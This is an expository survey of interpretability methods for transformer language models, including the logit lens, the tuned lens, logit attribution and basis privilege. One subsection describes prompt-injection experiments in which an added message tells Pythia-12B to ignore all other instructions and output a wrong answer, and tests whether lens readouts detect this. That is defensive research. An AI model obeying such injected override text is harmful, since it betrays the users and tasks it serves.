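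Chang and colleagues then used the lens to measure how quickly the model switches to listening. When a user interrupted it, the probability that the middle layers gave to the user's next sound stayed low for about 0.6 seconds. They computed a steering vector from the difference between hidden states during speaking and listening, and added it at the moment of interruption. This raised correct answers from 28% to 45%, and the share of responses that mentioned the interruption's first word from 40% to 72%. The delay in the readout therefore probably reflects a real delay in processing, though the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on its predictions of the user's words.

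### Splitting a score among the parts

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. So, apart from normalization, a token's logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding and from every attention head and MLP. Direct logit attribution computes each contribution as the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector. In the example above, the layers between the two states contributed 2.5 to Paris and −1 to France.

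For attention heads, the reading depends on where in the computation one takes the vector. A head first computes a short vector in its own coordinates, which the layer's output matrix then maps into the residual stream. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) compared the top 50 tokens of heads in GPT-2 medium with those of the layers the heads belong to. The tokens overlapped clearly after the output matrix but showed no relationship before it. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention layer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. Of its two largest heads, one unembedded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other to "cities".

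The top token for one part of a model can differ from the token that part helps to produce. Katz and Belinkov also ran "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through GPT-2 small. One attention layer's output unembedded to "John", with "Mary" at about 2%. Adding this output to the residual stream gave a state that unembedded to "Mary" at almost 93%. This can happen because logits, unlike probabilities, add up. One head in that layer ranked "Mary" last in the vocabulary. Its main effect was to lower the score of the right answer, which a list of its top tokens would not have shown.

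Attribution can also describe a rule instead of a single word. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that solves a puzzle by placing digits in a grid. One attention head lowered a digit's logit for every cell of a column if the digit was already in that column, and raised it if the digit was absent.

### Why the normalization scale must stay fixed

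The final normalization complicates this addition because it divides by the root-mean-square of the whole state, which depends on all the parts together. Suppose the final state is (3, 1) from the example, the sum of the earlier state (0.5, 2) and the update (2.5, −1). Its root-mean-square is $\sqrt{(9 + 1)/2} \approx 2.24$, so the logit of Paris after normalization is 3/2.24 = 1.34. Normalizing the two parts separately would give Paris logits of 0.34 and 1.31, which add up to about 1.66. Dividing both parts by 2.24 gives 0.22 and 1.12, which add up to the correct 1.34.

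Direct logit attribution therefore takes the scale from the real run and applies it to every component. In a model with RMSNorm, the contribution of a component with output $o_i$ to the logit of token $w$ is

$$c_i(w) = \frac{\gamma \odot o_i}{\mathrm{rms}(h_L)} \cdot W_U[w]$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned factors of the final normalization, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $W_U[w]$ is the token's unembedding vector. With the scale fixed, the contributions add up exactly, apart from rounding. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this on prompts that teach a model to label sentences with made-up words. The contributions matched the model's own logit to within 0.05. No single head contributed more than 0.2, so an answer that won by 1.3 needed at least seven heads. Reading any one of them would have revealed little about how the model chose its answer.

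Even when the parts' shares add up exactly to the score, a part's share can differ from how much the score would change without it. Removing the earlier state from the example leaves (2.5, −1), which has a smaller root-mean-square of 1.90 and gives Paris a logit of 1.31. The logit falls by only 0.03, although the earlier state's share under attribution was 0.22.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final state, normalized again, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. On average, the two differed by 49% of the typical effect (95% interval, 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the variable scale. This version had no discrepancy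 and predicted text only slightly worse than the original.

*READ* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that processes video. A component that lengthens the residual stream without changing its direction does not affect the logits after normalization, but attribution with a fixed scale still credits it with an effect.

### Attribution in practice

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) combined the logit lens with direct logit attribution to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word it has been told not to use. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. The comparisons below cover prompts where the model would give the obvious word at least 80% of the time without that instruction.

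Through layer 21 of the 28 layers (numbered from 0), the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability, with or without the instruction. The word's probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed. Some difference in the final score was inevitable, because Rana defined a failure by the appearance of the word. Most of the difference at the last layer came from the MLP, which added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

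Rana then tested the late layers by intervention, replacing the hidden state at the answer position with the state from the run without the instruction. Doing this before layer 18 changed almost nothing. Doing it after layer 26, one layer before the end, raised the word's probability by 0.24 in the successes. This agrees with the lens about where the instruction takes effect at that position, but earlier layers could still have processed the instruction at other positions. (In the first version of the paper, the code had normalized the last state twice. A simple check catches this error, since the lens at the last layer must reproduce the model's real output.)

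Attribution is less informative about a component when later layers change its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components erase part of what an early attention head writes into the residual stream. Attribution to the head still counts the erased part. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that a head's output may not point toward the answer until a later MLP transforms it. Because that transformation is nonlinear, no linear readout of the earlier state can recover its result.

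### Weights, gradients and features

Anything with the same dimensions as the hidden state can go through the unembedding matrix, including a model's weights, which are the same for every input. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h) \, v_i$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are fixed after training, so only the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) unembedded a sample of value vectors from GPT-2 and from a model trained on Wikipedia. One GPT-2 vector gave "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Graduate students read each vector's top 30 tokens and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens.

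In GPT-2, 37% of the value vectors' top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The value vectors are therefore more readable than random ones, but people also find patterns in meaningless lists, and most of the GPT-2 tokens fitted no pattern. The output of a whole MLP layer was harder to read than its individual value vectors. With punctuation and very common words excluded, only 12% of its top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern. The best evidence that the readings are useful is that Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weight of just ten value vectors.

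Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all the main weight matrices. For an attention head, they multiplied the matrix that reads from the stream by the one that writes to it, and projected both sides of the product into the vocabulary. Each entry in the result roughly measures how strongly attending to one token promotes another. Some heads in GPT-2 medium paired words by geography or gender, though Dar and colleagues picked their examples by hand.

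They also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 to classify movie reviews and projected the changes in its weights. The projections often gave words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the matrices that read from the residual stream but not for the ones that write to it, which is odd because the latter affect the output more directly. In another test, they passed hidden states from one model to another through their shared vocabulary. Three of eleven runs reached about 70% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the others did not clearly beat chance. The vocabulary seems to capture part of what the weights do, but not reliably.

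The same matrix can also unembed gradients, which training uses to change the weights. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a single training step teaches a model a new answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output is a vector of the same length as the hidden state, so one can unembed it. The target token should come out at the bottom of the ranking. For example, in the middle state (0.5, 2), Paris had a probability of 0.18. If "Paris" is the target, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the target. This gives −0.82 for Paris, 0.81 for France and 0.01 for "the". Multiplying the token vectors by these values and adding the results gives a gradient of (−0.83, 0.80), which unembeds to −0.83 for Paris and 0.80 for France. Training subtracts the gradient, so the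 step raises the logit for Paris.

Experiments by Katz and colleagues matched this. When they trained GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the lowest-ranked token at most layers was "Paris" or a related word, such as "Macron". They then wrote the target's unembedding vector into one MLP of GPT-2 XL without computing a gradient. This changed the answer to the edited prompt about as successfully as leading editing methods, but worked less well on paraphrases than ROME, one of those methods.

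The features that sparse autoencoders find are directions in the hidden state, so they have token readouts too. They can also break a layer's contribution into smaller pieces, which can reveal large contributions that cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), ordinary attribution showed the final layer contributing 0.7 logits toward one token over another. Features related to verification and checking contributed 3.5 logits in the same direction, but other features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that.

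### Reading later tokens

The logit lens gives scores for a single token, but a hidden state may also contain information about later tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this in the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and they asked whether they could already recover "York" from that same state.

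One of their methods trains a linear map from that state to the final state at the next position, then unembeds the result. Another transplants the state into an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue. The prompt can be an ordinary phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", or ten artificial embedding vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. The trained prompt worked best, recovering the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies. The test included only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and the model also received that token before predicting the one after it.

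Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. When the last token before the prediction was at least four characters long, the trained prompt scored 52% at layer 14 and the linear map scored 24%. Pal and colleagues take this to mean that the hidden state contains some of the information in a form that a linear map can't extract. Alternatively, the layers after the transplant may compute part of the answer, turning a state that represents something like "this arena's location" into "York".

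## Why does the logit lens fail on some models, and what does the tuned lens repair?

The logit lens works on GPT-2 because GPT-2's layers keep roughly the same coordinates from one to the next. In many other models, the coordinates change more between layers. When Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens's output was uninterpretable before layer 21. They were using a more generous version of the lens, which nostalgebraist had tried on GPT-Neo in 2021 and which passes the state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. The lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often just the input token, so the lens's top-ranked token is not always a guess about the next one.

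A forum thread, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, traces part of the trouble in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo to its embeddings. The embedding vectors have an average length of 11.4, but the average of all the vectors has a length of 11. So every token's vector is nearly the same large vector $c$, plus a smaller difference $\delta$ of its own. GPT-Neo uses one matrix to embed and unembed. Leaving normalization aside, unembedding the vector of token $i$ gives token $j$ the score

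$$(c + \delta_i)\cdot(c + \delta_j) = c\cdot\delta_j + \delta_i\cdot\delta_j + (\text{terms that are the same for every } j)$$

The softmax ignores the terms in parentheses. The product $\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$ depends on the input, but $c\cdot\delta_j$ does not. If $c\cdot\delta_j$ varies more from token to token than $\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$ does, the same token gets the highest score for every input. One commenter found such a case, in which the readout was always the token with the longest vector. In GPT-2, the same test returns the input token.

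### Predictable errors

Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, its probabilities can be systematically off. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability under the lens over all positions in a dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages, which they call the lens's bias. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so a typical token got 16 to 32 times less probability from the lens than from the model. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger.

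Some evidence supports reading the sequence of readouts as a model gradually refining its prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, every layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the prediction error at least 95% of the time, although the alignment was weak (a cosine of at most 0.05). Deleting any single layer other than the first barely hurt the model's predictions.

A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that anyone could predict beforehand. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" a probability of 1% on average, while the final output gives it 5%. Someone who knows this could buy tickets at the lens's price of 1 cent, each paying a dollar if a token drawn from the final output is "the", and collect 5 cents per ticket on average. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits inconsistent beliefs a Dutch book. So when "the" becomes more likely between layer 10 and the final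 output, the reason may be that the lens consistently underestimates it, not that the model found evidence for it in the text.

Removing the bias is necessary for reading the trajectory as belief updating, but not sufficient, because a lens that ignored its input and always returned the average frequency of each token would also have no bias.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero. This is reasonable only if those updates average about zero, and nothing in training requires that. The later layers might add much the same vector on every input, and the unembedding might depend on it. In the previous section's example, the middle state was (0.5, 2) and the lens gave "France" 81%. If the remaining layers add (1.5, −0.5) on average across many prompts, a better estimate of the final state is (2, 1.5), which unembeds to 62% "Paris" and 38% "France".

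A few very large dimensions also cause trouble. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, named them rogue dimensions. They studied cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, in four transformers, including XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180 and the other 767 averaged about −0.08. In the two layers before the last, one dimension accounted for over 99% of the similarity between randomly chosen tokens.

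Rogue dimensions cause problems for the logit lens because they are spread unevenly across layers and affect the scale of the final normalization. With numbers like XLNet's, a single rogue dimension would make all the other entries about eight times smaller after RMS normalization. A lens that applies the last layer's normalization to a state without the usual outlier, or with a different one, can therefore get the scale badly wrong. It is less clear how much models depend on these dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated similarity scores did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way, but Belrose and colleagues cite other work in which removing an outlier did drastic damage.

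The last cause is representational drift. Belrose and colleagues measured it in Pythia-12B by computing a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less alike the more layers lay between them, and the final layer's often differed sharply from those just before it. The final layer's matrix matters most here because the unembedding is fitted to the final state.

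### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens gives each layer a small correction before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates, like the (1.5, −0.5) above. The square matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. For example, if a layer stored the France coordinate first and the Paris coordinate second, the state would be (2, 0.5) and the logit lens would use each coordinate in place of the other. A matrix that swaps the two entries could fix this for every input, which no constant vector could do. Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator.

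To train the translators, they left the model itself unchanged and minimized the KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) \right) \right]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the token that actually comes next in the text. If it were trained on the actual token, it might learn to predict text better than the model does from the same hidden state.

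Each translator starts with $A_\ell$ leaving the state unchanged and $b_\ell$ at zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in all. The text came from a held-out portion of the model's training data where available. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

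One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for every layer, but in the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each would have 80 million entries, compared with 2.6 million for a translator's matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also needed more training and often ended up predicting worse.

The tuned lens outperformed the logit lens on the measures it was designed to improve. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, its perplexity was much lower. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token; a value of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.) Its bias was also much smaller, and it gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo. In early layers, the state contains little information about the next token, so the best guess is often a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that such words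 dominate the tuned lens's readouts in those layers.

A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers too. Belrose and colleagues measured the transfer penalty, the rise in prediction error when a translator is used on a layer it wasn't trained for. In Pythia-12B, the penalty tended to be lower the more similar the two layers' covariance matrices were, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This supports drift as an explanation for the logit lens's failures. Translators transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

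Translators trained on a model also work after the model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and used it on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, replacing only the unembedding with Vicuna's. The transferred lens did about as well on conversations as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on general text its divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

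The divergence that remains after training a tuned lens can also be used to compare models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared a version of OLMo-1B that uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens with one that uses separate matrices. At the input layer, the remaining divergence was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 with separate ones. This is surprising, since sharing a matrix might be expected to bring input and output closer together. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that training shapes the shared matrix mainly for output, so the first layers receive poor input embeddings. The two versions also had somewhat different training data, so the matrix may not account for the whole gap. Sharing alone also can't explain why the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, because GPT-2 shares its matrix too and the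 lens works better there.

A translator can also make meaningless vectors look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues unembedded the MLP value vectors of the smallest Pythia model they tested and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were in meaning. The average score was 0.080 with the logit lens and 0.163 with the tuned lens, but randomly shuffled weights scored 0.069 and 0.153, so the margin over chance hardly changed. The tuned lens had the larger margin in five of eight ways of reading the weights, and preliminary tests on larger models showed much less improvement.

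### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, arrived at a similar repair by ordinary linear regression. For any two layers $\ell < \ell'$, they found the matrix that best predicts the later state from the earlier one:

$$A_{\ell',\ell} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \left\| A\, h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \right\|^2$$

Here $s$ runs over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one randomly chosen position in each. To read a middle layer, one maps its state to the last layer and unembeds the result.

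The shortcut tries to reproduce a hidden state, while the tuned lens only has to reproduce the output probabilities. A shortcut can also end at any later layer, so it can skip a few layers and let the model compute the rest. Fitting the shortcut by regression takes much less computation than training the tuned lens on KL divergence, but the shortcut has no constant term to account for an average update. Neither paper compares the two methods' accuracy.

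On the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's own over 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did, at every layer up to 44. The gain was even clearer on BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For the blank after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", the logit lens's top tokens at the middle layer were "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while the shortcut's were "2009", "2008" and "2010". The model's final answer was "september", so the shortcut gave the right kind of word but not the word itself. Over 50 sentences, 85% of the shortcut's top-five tokens were grammatically plausible, compared with 53% for the logit lens.

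The maps carried over to a different kind of text fairly well. On the 24-layer GPT-2, maps fitted to Wikipedia and used on news, or the reverse, lost 5.5 to 8% in accuracy. The maps can also save computation by letting a model stop once an early readout is confident enough. When Yom Din and colleagues required 95% agreement with the full model, stopping early saved 3.3 of the 24 layers with the maps and 1.4 without them. A follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), passes the state through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the hidden state. For a state of 1,600 dimensions, each map then needs about 51,000 numbers instead of 2.6 million.

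The regressions suggest that much of the transformation from one layer's hidden state to another's is close to linear. However, a linear map could predict the final state well even if the model's own layers compute it differently.

### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

A trained readout might latch onto some pattern in the hidden state that predicts the output but plays no part in producing it. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, a search for the directions that matter most to the lens. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$, such as the lens, as

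$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v)) \right) \right]$$

where $r(h, v)$ is the hidden state with the information along $v$ erased. The search first finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens. It then finds the most influential direction at right angles to the first one, then the most influential at right angles to both, and so on.

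The method erases a direction by setting the state's component along it to the average over a dataset, rather than to zero. Suppose states always have a component of about 40 along some direction. That component carries almost no information about the input, but the network may still depend on it. If it does, setting the component to zero would do a lot of damage and make the direction look informative, while setting it to 40 would change almost nothing.

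Belrose and colleagues found these directions at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, then erased them one at a time from the model's hidden states and let the remaining layers run. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was also somewhat sensitive to directions that barely affected the lens, since every erasure changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

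This is good evidence against the worry about irrelevant patterns, at least for that model. But the search starts from the lens, so it can't show that the lens picks up everything the later layers use.

A direction could also matter to both the lens and the model but affect them in different ways. Stimulus–response alignment tests for this. It takes the ten most influential directions and replaces the state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen other text, at one token position. The stimulus $S$ is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's. Their alignment is a cosine similarity,

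$$\mathrm{sim}(S, R) = \frac{\langle S, R \rangle_w}{\|S\|_w \, \|R\|_w}$$

where the weights $w$ are the model's original probabilities, so that rare tokens count for little. If the swap makes "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely in both outputs, the alignment is close to 1. If the two outputs move in opposite directions, it is negative. In Pythia-160M, alignment rose toward the later layers, where there is less computation left to come between the stimulus and the response. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

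### Using the trajectory to detect attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia-12B nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the log-probability that the lens gave to each possible answer. They fitted standard outlier detectors to these layer-by-layer values for normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors flagged the injected prompts.

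The table shows results for one of the two detectors, the local outlier factor. The score is the probability that an injected prompt looks more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline measures how far a middle-layer hidden state lies from the states that normal prompts produce, without using words.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
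| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was close to perfect on five tasks, but the baseline was perfect on those five and on one more. The tuned lens clearly beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge. So the trajectory contains a signal of the attack, but one can usually find it at least as well without translating the hidden state into words. The table also makes the tuned lens look too good compared with the logit lens, which scored 0.89 on BoolQ and 0.93 on QNLI with the other detector. All the attacks used the same message apart from the wrong answer, so we can infer little from these results about attackers who vary their wording.

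The tuned lens has a clearer advantage in measuring how hard an example is. For each question, Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia-12B needs before its top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the two measures were positively correlated on all eleven tasks reported. On QQP, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

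For some purposes, the choice of lens makes little difference. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on lens readouts to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. On Llama 3 8B, the classifiers were 78.2% accurate with the logit lens and 77.9% accurate with the tuned lens.

### A lens trained to anticipate the answer

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final output. In the Paris example, the logit lens's reading of the middle state diverges from the final output by 1.68 bits. Adding the average update (1.5, −0.5) cuts this to 0.24 bits, a large improvement by the training objective. But suppose the model had worked out the country first and was about to use it to look up the capital. Then "France" would have been the correct description of the middle state, and training would have pushed the lens away from it.

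The matrix can also learn some of the computation that the model does in later layers. If a state that points toward a country is usually followed by an output that names its capital, $A_\ell$ can learn to map the country's direction to the capital's. "Paris" would then appear in the readout before the model had computed it, which makes it hard to tell from the tuned lens at which layer the model performs a computation. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports that a tuned lens makes the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier than direct unembedding does, but some of that difference may come from the lens itself.

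According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that the tuned lens skips intermediate concepts more often than the logit lens does.

Training the tuned lens to match the model's next-token prediction also works poorly at positions where that prediction means little. *LatentLens* (2026) tested language models that receive an image as vectors placed among the text tokens. At those image positions, the tuned lens produced less interpretable readouts than the logit lens for three of four models, and improved them by only 1.8 percentage points for the fourth. For one of the three, it improved readouts in early layers but worsened them by 31 to 44 points in late ones.

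The tuned lens's better predictions can be a disadvantage when the aim is to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to choose a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, taking the layer where the lens scored highest, and compared these choices with the best layer from an exhaustive search. The logit lens chose the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens chose a layer three steps too early, where steering had 8% of its best effect. This is probably because a steering vector goes into the raw hidden state, where no translator converts it for the layers that follow.

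## How far does a reading depend on the choice of basis?

The numbers in a hidden state depend on the set of axes, or basis, used to measure it, just as a town's coordinates depend on the map's grid. Describing a network one unit at a time makes sense only if the network's own axes are meaningful. The logit lens does not require meaningful axes, but it does require the middle layers to use the same axes as the last layer. Any readout in words also depends on the model's token vectors, which are far too numerous to form a basis.

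### Nonlinear functions single out the neurons

Suppose two neurons in an MLP receive the inputs 1 and −1 and apply ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves them unchanged because neither is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the inputs of these neurons therefore changes what the network computes.

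In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out which linear maps can pass through common nonlinear functions. A map passes through if applying it before the function has the same effect as applying some linear map after it. For ReLU, the only invertible maps that pass through are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reordering works. With no nonlinear function, every invertible map passes through.

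They also checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the layers after it. The network lost much less accuracy with a transformation that ReLU allows than with a random rotation.

Neurons have a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture or training makes special. A transformer's residual stream should not have one, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one by one.

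A privileged basis isn't necessarily readable. ReLU makes the neuron axes matter to the computation, but it doesn't guarantee that any neuron matches a concept people would recognize.

### Do single units mean more than random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in a network that recognized handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs. For each unit or direction, they picked the highest-scoring images from a set not used in training. The images for single units clearly had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke, and so did the images for random directions, such as a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that its individual units are no better for inspection than a random basis. However, they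 judged the similarities by eye, from a few top images per direction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units numerically instead of judging them by eye. They used images in which people had labeled the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, such as "lamp" or "striped". For each unit, they marked the region where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared it with the labeled region for every concept. The score was the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a unit's best score was above 0.04, it counted as a detector for that concept.

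That threshold is lenient, though Bau and colleagues report that they found the same overall pattern with other thresholds. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, in a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. No rotation destroyed information, because the next layer could undo it and produce the same answers. The concepts had lined up with the original units more closely than with random directions, which contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version, found that rotation significantly reduced the number of distinct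 concepts in both networks it tested.

A direction passes the 2013 test if the few images that activate it most strongly have something in common, but it passes the 2017 test only if its high activations coincide with a particular concept across a whole dataset.

If nonlinear functions align concepts with units, single units should lose their advantage where no such function acts. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by removing the ReLU from the outputs of the residual blocks in ResNet-50. Rotation made units less interpretable in the normal network, as before, but made no difference in the modified one. It even increased the number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinear function at that point. Both networks without the function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so the neurons lost their advantage because they became much less readable,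 not because random directions became as readable as ordinary neurons.

### The illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined why random directions look meaningful. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and took the last layer's 768-dimensional hidden state at the marker that opens each sentence. They then found the sentences that scored highest on a single coordinate.

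For coordinate 221, the top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia collection began with dates and reported historical events, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences in a set scored highest along some direction or were drawn at random. Two annotators had to agree that there was a pattern.

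| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a single coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The samples are small, but single coordinates show no sign of doing better than random directions. This is expected in theory, since the last hidden state belongs to BERT's residual stream. Across the four collections, each coordinate had 2.5 unrelated patterns on average.

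Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about the hidden states. Sentences on the same subject lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from one or a few clusters and resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction ends in a different cluster for each collection. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns. Outliers contributed as well, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of all the top results for that collection, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the outliers.

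Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by their score on a coordinate, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did, compared with almost none expected by chance. So a pattern among top examples is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning, but the evidence is much stronger if the same pattern appears in several unrelated datasets.

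### Why the residual stream has special coordinates anyway

In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, such as the rogue dimensions in the previous section. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. At a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

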